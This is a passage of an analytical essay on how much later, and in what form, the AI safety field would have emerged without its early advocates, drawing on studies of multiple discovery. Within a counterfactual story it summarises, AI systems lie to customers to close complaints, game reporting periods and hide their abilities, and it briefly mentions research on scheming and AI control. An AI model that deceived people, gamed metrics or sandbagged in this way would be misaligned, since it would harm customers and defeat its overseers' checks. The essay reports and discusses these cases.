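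The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. When it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But the arrival of Soviet results doesn't seem to have transformed American mathematics. Clancy suggests that Americans may have already learned of the most important Soviet ideas or found them independently.

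### Ideas that look important beforehand

That last possibility is Clancy's exception. If an idea obviously matters, many people look for it, and the hazard rate rises. Hill and Stein could measure this because a protein's potential importance is partly visible before anyone starts work on it. Biologists know, for example, whether it occurs in humans and how much others have written about it. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved independently received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest.

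Clancy thinks a hazard rate of 10% a year is plausible for an important idea. At that rate, the chance that nobody else discovers it within twenty years is only 12%, and the chance of a second discoverer passes 50% in under seven years. At 2.5% a year, reaching 50% takes more than 27 years.

He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance only becomes clear afterwards. Few people look for them, so if one person gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else has the idea. A few such ideas turn out to have big effects. This also helps explain why lists like Ogburn and Thomas's are so impressive, since they mostly contain famous inventions and discoveries, which are the ones most likely to have had several people working on them.

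Whitty's mathematical examples suggest that the number of people able to have an idea matters as well as the number who would want it. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto proved a theorem that became a foundation of computer science, and Leonid Levin in Moscow discovered roughly the same thing at about the same time. The methods were already available in both countries. But Tom Fowler's 1998 proof of a conjecture about colouring graphs relied on difficult methods that only a small, well-coordinated group could use. Whitty thinks there was hardly any chance that anyone else would have proved it that year.

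Multiples can also be less similar than they seem. Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on the conservation of energy, which several people supposedly discovered at once in the 1840s. Kuhn thought they had found various pieces of the theory, which other people then put together. Newton and Leibniz also had different versions of calculus, and British mathematicians fell behind for about a century partly because they kept to Newton's awkward notation. So even when an idea has a second discoverer, it can matter who comes first.

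### Forty million articles

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) is the largest test of Merton's thesis so far. It uses citation data from more than 40 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2020. It measures whether a paper replaced the work it built on with the disruption index. To calculate a paper's index, you count the later papers that cite only that paper, those that cite both it and its references, and those that cite only its references. You then subtract the second number from the first and divide by the total of all three. If the numbers are 80, 20 and 50, the index is (80 − 20) / 150 = 0.4. A paper that made its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, and a paper that everyone cites alongside its predecessors scores close to −1.

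Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers that scored above 0.2 and had at least 100 citations, and identified each paper's most-cited reference. They counted two papers as a multiple when both had replaced the same reference. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 each built on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof and offered a new way of treating it.

They found that the number of papers per multiple has a long tail, with far more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. The same pattern appears in Merton's list, Simonton's list and the protein database. They conclude that the mathematics of the Poisson model is wrong, but that Merton was right that breakthroughs come in multiples and so are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. In their view, funding and collaboration still affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

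The long tail is good evidence that discoveries cluster but weaker evidence that they are inevitable. The simplest explanation is that people search much harder for some ideas than for others. If so, the sought-after ideas have plenty of other potential discoverers, while many singletons have none. This is Clancy's conclusion, and it differs slightly from Merton's. The sample also consists of papers that had already succeeded, so it provides little evidence about breakthroughs that nobody made.

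Two teams can also replace the same earlier work without making the same discovery. One of the paper's main examples is the structure of DNA. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick, and separately Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, rejected an earlier model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they built their model, so the two teams weren't independent.

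The disruption index can also hide multiples, as Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. Suppose two teams make a breakthrough at the same time and later papers cite both. If the first team's paper cites the second's, the index counts all those later papers as evidence that the first did not replace earlier work. That one citation can move a paper from 1 to −1. Kim and colleagues built a different measure and looked at the ten papers on which it disagreed most with the index. In all ten cases, separate teams had reached the same result or one team had split a breakthrough between two papers. So Li and colleagues have probably missed some real multiples as well as including some false ones.

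### Spray cans and self-copying machines

Most of this evidence is about theorems, proteins and inventions. A warning that a technology is dangerous is a different kind of idea, and nobody seems to have compiled a list of such warnings. Two cases from the 1970s and 1980s give some sense of the range.

In the early 1970s companies were making hundreds of thousands of tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, every year for spray cans and refrigerators. The British scientist James Lovelock had detected them in the air far out at sea, and wrote in 1973 that they presented "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the CFCs went, and worked out that they drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Each chlorine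 atom comes out of the reaction intact, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland published this in *Nature* in June 1974.

Only two people worked out the danger of CFCs, but others were close. In 1973, while studying exhaust from the planned space shuttle, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone at the University of Michigan independently worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone. Paul Crutzen had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar way, and in 1971 Harold Johnston warned that supersonic aircraft might release enough of them to do damage. Lovelock's measurements were already in print, so somebody else would probably have connected CFCs with chlorine before long.

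Without Molina and Rowland, the worry could also hardly have come much more than a decade later. In 1985 a British team reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, using measurements that had begun in the 1950s, and it would presumably have found the hole without their work. But governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, only two years after that report, and they could act so quickly partly because scientists had been studying the problem since 1974.

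The second case is that of Eric Drexler, an American engineer. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described microscopic machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. A machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would have nearly 70 billion descendants after ten hours. Drexler warned that if such machines could feed on ordinary organic matter, they might spread like pollen and turn all living things to dust within days. He called this the "gray goo problem".

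Novelists had imagined something similar. In Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), swarms of tiny machines have wiped out almost all land life on another planet, and in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), engineered cells consume most of North America. The physicist Richard Feynman had talked about building things atom by atom in 1959, but he gave no such warning. Drexler seems to have been the only one to arrive independently at the worry as a technical argument about a machine that somebody might build. Bill Joy, who made it famous in 2000, got it from him.

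Others might have come to Drexler's worry independently, as Merton would have suspected, if his book had not been so popular that most people interested in the subject soon heard of it. But more people had a reason to look into CFCs, which were already on sale and could be detected by anyone with the right instrument. Atmospheric chemists were also paid to ask what gases do in the sky. Nobody had built Drexler's machines, so it was nobody's job to ask what they might do, as was also the case with superintelligence in those years.

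## How much later, and how different, would the field have been?

Without Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their circle, people would still have been warning in the 2000s that machines might destroy humanity. The full argument would probably have come together about ten years later than it did. The field's delay is much harder to estimate, because it depends on when progress in AI would have frightened somebody else into founding the field.

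### Idea, argument and field

The idea that AI poses an existential risk would have appeared no later without its early advocates. Four people or groups seem to have reached it separately before 1970, and at least five more writers published it between 1989 and 2005 without the advocates' help. Most of the public knew it from films. One person in the discussion under *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that films had spread the idea so widely that the Pope and the United Nations might have spoken up without the movement.

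Several people found parts of the argument, but only the advocates seem to have combined them. By 2013, though, Omohundro had explained why a machine with almost any goal would seek resources, Russell was working on why people are bad at stating goals, and Good's idea of an intelligence explosion had been in print for almost fifty years. Omohundro and Russell both knew the advocates' work by then, but neither seems to have depended on it. Someone could probably have put the argument together from these parts by about 2015, twelve years after Bostrom's paperclip paper.

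The finer points might have taken longer. A defender of Yudkowsky has said that Yudkowsky held back some of his arguments for years to see whether anyone else would come up with them. The idea is clever but makes a poor test in practice, because outsiders can't check which arguments he held back, and people who expect him to write something down have less reason to work it out themselves.

There is no record of anyone else founding the field independently. Michie came closest, but he failed. Rees's centre at Cambridge was partly influenced by the advocates, and the AAAI panel of 2009 produced a report and went no further. Merton might have counted Wei Dai as a hidden second founder because he left the problem to others, but Dai left it before anybody had started work on it. Without Yudkowsky, Dai would still have gone into cryptography, and he might have returned to the problem years later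 when he noticed that nobody was working on it.

### Why figures from science are a poor guide

Clancy's figures suggest that the chance of someone else making an ordinary discovery in a given year is about 2.5%, and perhaps 10% if the discovery obviously matters. These figures describe people who publish results, which is different from founding a field.

Scientists compete to be first, so many discoveries are made by several people at nearly the same time, but nobody was competing to found an institute for superintelligence. For most of the 2000s, AI researchers usually found the subject strange when someone raised it. A founder therefore probably has fewer potential replacements than a scientific discoverer does.

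When one team publishes the shape of a protein, its rivals can stop working on it, but founding an institute makes it easier for other people to work on the problem, because they have colleagues to talk to and donors who have already heard of it. Many of the people who look like possible replacements for the founders were their recruits. By one former student's count, about a dozen people who attended the same university college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time on AI safety, far more than from the other colleges there. They probably talked to one another, since it is unlikely that the college happened to admit a dozen people who would each have thought of the problem alone.

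A field can also fail after someone has started it, unlike a theorem, which stays proved even if its discoverer loses interest. Michie's group, for example, dissolved as soon as the conference was over.

Finally, the chance of a second founder surely changes with time. The protein database gave biologists roughly the same incentive in 2005 as in 2010, but AI was far more impressive in 2023 than in 2000. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because of what they saw AI systems do, so any calculation that uses a fixed rate leaves out what persuaded them.

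### A rough calculation

Suppose that in each year from the start of 2000, if nobody outside the advocates' circle has yet founded a lasting field, there is a chance h that someone does. The chance that nobody has after n years is (1 − h)^n.

If h stays at 2.5% a year, the chance that nobody founds the field in 23 years is 0.975^23, or about 0.56. So there is about a 44% chance that somebody has founded it by the start of 2023, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until 2027.

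If the rate instead rises to 20% in 2012, when neural networks began to work well, the chance of no founder by 2023 is 0.975^12 × 0.8^11, or about 0.06. A founder is then about 94% likely by 2023, and the median date is about 2014.

Both rates are assumptions. The 2.5% comes from ordinary research projects, and the 20% is twice what Clancy thinks plausible for an important idea. The record is at least consistent with the lower rate, because at 2.5% a year, a thirty-year period without a founder, such as 1970 to 2000, would happen about 47% of the time.

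The assumption that the rate jumped in 2012 is easier to doubt. Krueger's colleagues in Montreal had a closer view of deep learning's first successes than almost anyone, and few of them worried about existential risk. If they are typical, the jump might not have come until ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The table also shows that case, with the same two rates and the jump in 2023.

| Assumption | Founder by 2012 | Founder by 2023 | Founder by 2027 | Median date |
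|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year throughout | 26% | 44% | 50% | 2027 |
| 2.5%, then 20% from 2012 | 26% | 94% | 97% | 2014 |
| 2.5%, then 20% from 2023 | 26% | 44% | 77% | 2023 |

The date of the jump matters much more than the other numbers. Moving it from 2012 to 2023 delays the median by almost ten years. If the jump comes in 2012, changing the early rate to 1% or 5% puts the median between 2012 and 2014, and halving the later rate to 10% delays the median by only two years.

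So how much later the field would have emerged without Yudkowsky and Bostrom depends on how impressive AI had to become before an AI researcher, or someone around them, founded something. The evidence is mixed. Russell raised the subject in 2013, soon after deep learning took off, but he might have taken longer if outsiders had not raised it first.

The table may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that every founder succeeds. If 2.5% and 20% are instead the chances that somebody tries, and only one attempt in three lasts, the median in the 2012 case moves from 2014 to about 2020. Even one in three may be too high, since Michie is the only earlier example.

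### A world where nobody raises the alarm

The calculation treats the rest of history as fixed. In October 2025 David Manheim published *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a story in which the rest of history changes too. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) In the story, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the people who founded the leading AI companies, Hinton and Russell never worry, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist.

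Without the early advocates, neural networks would still have started to work in 2012, but companies would have taken years longer to buy the hardware for large ones. Nobody would have described the technology as "general". Cloud companies would have begun selling access to language models in 2021, regarding them as skilled imitators of text and treating bad outputs as the customer's problem. Hardly anyone would have trained models on human ratings, because a list of forbidden words is cheaper.

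The accidents begin in 2025. A telephone company rewards its customer-service system for the number of complaints it closes per minute, and the system learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. A medium-sized trading firm goes bankrupt after its models keep citing research that other models at the firm wrote. The companies respond by adding monitoring screens, and nobody calls for a pause. In 2026, software that manages warehouse robots learns to delay repairs until just after each reporting period ends, so the firm's results are excellent for the quarter and bad the month after.

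Around this time the companies discover that much bigger models are much better, and they have plenty of money to spend on them. By 2027 very capable models run much of the economy, and some deliberately hide their abilities without anyone noticing. In 2028 safety looks urgent, but it is probably too late. AI progress started more slowly than in the real world and then caught up quickly, which left almost no time to prepare.

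Manheim disputes the belief, held by some people in the movement, that they made things worse by getting others excited about AI. He argues that without them, people would have had a little more time before powerful AI but would have wasted it. He also says that "none of this is evidence", since he made it up.

The story assumes more than the absence of the early advocates. Russell and Norvig asked "What if we do succeed?" in 1995, and Hinton had his own reasons to fear that people couldn't control machines cleverer than themselves. Manheim removes their concern as well, so the lack of concern in the story follows from its assumptions. The fast ending also depends partly on a subplot, unrelated to Yudkowsky, in which the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines licenses its technology to everyone and chip production takes off.

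The most persuasive reply came from a commenter who thought the world would most likely look much the same, at least up to 2025. Different people would run different companies, and AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind, with less attention to the possibility of doom and less work on alignment. The commenter argued that people would have wanted to build thinking machines without Yudkowsky. Introductory philosophy courses covered the idea, the chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event, and Kurzweil and Moravec were forecasting when computers would overtake people. On this view, Yudkowsky sped things up slightly by introducing founders to investors, and without him someone else would have made similar introductions a bit later.

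Manheim replied that people who say this aren't taking counterfactuals seriously, because they assume that technology follows a fixed path. His example was solar power, which he said people abandoned for a couple of decades when there was no excitement or market pressure behind it. He also pointed to the difference between AI firms that began with a concern for safety and those that didn't, and he asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on language models, given their goals. Above all, he thought his critics assumed that engineers would by default use ideas that had taken a decade of theory and debate to develop, even though the counterfactual removes that debate.

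Solar power isn't a very good example for Manheim. Interest in it faded largely because oil became cheap again, whereas even in his story language models save their buyers a lot of money. His point about ideas is better. Another commenter suggested that chatbot companions would have led people to the same ideas, because some would have driven users to suicide and politicians would have demanded that companies teach chatbots human values. Manheim answered that engineers would have patched such failures one at a time, like any other bug, without concluding that the system had goals of its own. The commenter eventually agreed that the suggestion was unlikely, because so little had been done in the real world about Meta's badly behaved chatbots.

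Manheim and his main critic disagree mostly about how AI itself would have developed. They largely agree about the concern, since the critic also expects that without the early advocates there would have been less attention to doom and less work on alignment. Their dispute is still relevant to the delay, because a late start for the field would matter less if AI were equally late.

Yudkowsky founded his institute about 22 years before ChatGPT. Suppose that without him the field had started in 2014 and AI had been delayed by one year. The field would then have had about ten years before the equivalent of ChatGPT. Some members of the movement think it sped AI up by around five years, which would give the field about fourteen. Even then, there would have been less warning without the advocates, because AI would have been delayed by fewer years than the field. One member also argues that the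 delay to AI would shrink over time, because hardware would keep getting cheaper while nobody used it for large models. Latecomers would then progress much faster, as they do in Manheim's story.

It is less clear how much the early years mattered. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) is based on a table of 323 documented events in the field from 2005 to June 2026. Only nine of the events it counts by era fall before 2014, and the table shows almost no funding before then. Grants came to about $128 million in the six years from 2014 and $335 million between 2024 and mid-2026. The early entries need some caution, because the table dates Yudkowsky's institute to 2005, five years late, and its compiler warns that recent years have much fuller coverage. Measured by people and money, a field that began in 2014 would have missed very little, but it would have lacked the finished argument and people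 like Karnofsky, who had spent years learning about the subject before he had large sums to give away.

### What the field would have studied

A field that started later with different founders would probably have asked different questions. The advocates relied on decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, and they pictured a powerful machine, such as the paperclip maximiser, as an agent that always takes the action with the best expected result. In 2013 Yudkowsky's institute turned from public outreach to the mathematics of idealised agents. One topic was logical induction, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

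This came only partly from the founders' taste. As Burden et al. point out, AI research at the time was also moving towards models of rational agents, so a founder from a university department might have started with similar mathematics. But there were other starting points, and people had already begun working from some of them.

| Possible starting point | Central question | People already heading there |
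|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and decision theory | What would a superintelligence with the wrong goal do? | Yudkowsky, Bostrom |
| Software engineering | How can we be sure a complex program won't do damage along the way? | Weld and Etzioni in 1994, the AAAI panel in 2009 |
| Ethics and law | Whom does the system treat unfairly, and who is liable when it does harm? | Gebru and other critics of the companies |
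| Security | What could a criminal or a hostile government do with it? | Joy in 2000, Bengio in early 2023 |

Ethics and law is the best-documented alternative, because researchers built that field with little help from the advocates. They study topics such as biased hiring software, privacy and accountability, and still have few links with AI safety researchers. Without the advocates, the ethics researchers would have been the obvious people for a newspaper or a parliament to call when ChatGPT came out, and public debate would have focused more on discrimination and liability and less on extinction.

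In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That definition covers a study of biased hiring software as much as a study of runaway superintelligence. They argue that it is in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. This supports the view that the field's boundary is partly a result of its origins, because the harms AI can do don't by themselves explain why one group's research came to be called "safety" and another's "ethics".

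However, the founders' kind of work has shrunk as a share of the field, because it stayed at roughly the same low level while the field grew much bigger. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, work on foundations and strategy makes up six of the nine events from 2005 to 2013 (67%) and about five of the 82 from 2024 to 2026 (6%), while technical work on AI systems rises to about 60%. Bostrom's institute closed in 2024, and the same year Yudkowsky's moved from technical research to communications and policy.

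Researchers began experimenting on large language models once they had them, and a field founded in 2014 or 2023 would surely have done the same. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's ratings. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who were both working on safety, helped develop it in 2017. The yearly number of papers that match a search for it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because it had become an ordinary part of building AI. Customers plainly prefer a chatbot that does what they ask, so it is hard to believe that companies would have neglected the method for long because ratings are expensive, which is why they neglect it in Manheim's story.

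The founders' clearest influence on today's research is the suspicion that a machine may be working against the people who test it. A reliability engineer wants to know how often a system fails, while a researcher influenced by Bostrom also wants to know whether it fails on purpose and whether it behaves well only when watched. Research on scheming, meaning AI that hides its aims, starts from this suspicion. So does AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to get around the safeguards. Researchers who shared Samuel's view would have had little reason to study either, because he thought a machine has no aims that its programmers didn't give it.

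One forum commenter imagines a replacement field that stays accidentally limited to product safety, where researchers check that the AI follows instructions and it does so until it kills everyone. A field that began with software reliability could well have stayed that narrow for some years, but it is less likely to have stayed so permanently. The telephone company's system in Manheim's story lies to customers because lying is rewarded, much as McCarthy's machine with the reward button might have controlled its designer. Researchers who saw enough such cases would probably have begun to wonder what else their systems were hiding.

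The experience of one former OpenAI safety researcher suggests that a different starting point might have led to many of the same conclusions. The researcher knew of Yudkowsky's institute but disliked its approach, and started on the problem before reading *Superintelligence*. Coming from numerical computing, where every answer is slightly wrong and the skill lies in stopping small errors from growing, the researcher preferred simple models of systems that make mistakes to models of perfect reasoners. The researcher also thought that most of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's intuitions could easily be repaired to work for such systems. This is only one case, though, and not an independent one.

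### Habits of reasoning

The forum user evalu can easily imagine AI safety without its early advocates, and thinks their largest contribution was to tie the subject to rationalism and careful thinking. LessWrong was about reasoning before it was about AI. Its members try to attach probabilities to their beliefs, say openly when they change their minds, and follow an argument even when the conclusion sounds silly, which must have helped in 2005, when concern about AI risk sounded that way.

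Other forum users were less sure. One pointed out that GiveWell and the effective altruists had brought careful habits of their own. This user also suspected that the community mostly attracts people who already care about good reasoning, and only sometimes improves anyone's reasoning. If so, many of the same people would have been just as careful in another movement. A second user warned that subcultures commonly think of themselves as unusually virtuous, so members should be wary of that belief. A third thought that evalu's description of clever people who avoid conflict with their allies already fit much of the real movement, particularly those who work for AI companies.

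*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes how the movement spread its ideas about effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. It names four channels: online communities (including career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Of these, university departments make much use only of research papers. If a professor had founded the field, it would probably have relied on doctoral students, grants and journals, and grown more slowly.

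The field's speed had a downside, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer is an AI news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers in the field live in the same few cities, publish on the same forums and share friends and funders, so it is easy for them to mistake agreement for truth. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the usual academic conferences. Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at those conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write the papers, and that they were too busy.

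Some of this comes from what the founders believed. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years is unlikely to wait a year for a journal to reply. But a field that publishes quickly among friends can go a long time without anyone testing its assumptions. For example, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the classic arguments conflated a sudden jump to human-level AI with a sudden jump from there to superintelligence, so reasons to expect one seemed to support the other. One group of outsiders compared research on AI scheming to attempts half a century ago to teach language to apes, in which scientists who hoped for a result saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there.

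These criticisms are fair, though the field is less uniform than it looks from outside. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewers asked specialists about the main threats and what to do about them. Many gave the traditional answer, that the chief danger is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more disputed the standard views than the interviewers had expected.

A field that began in universities would have had its own blind spots. Peer review would have caught some weak arguments, but for years the reviewers would have been the researchers who laughed at the subject.
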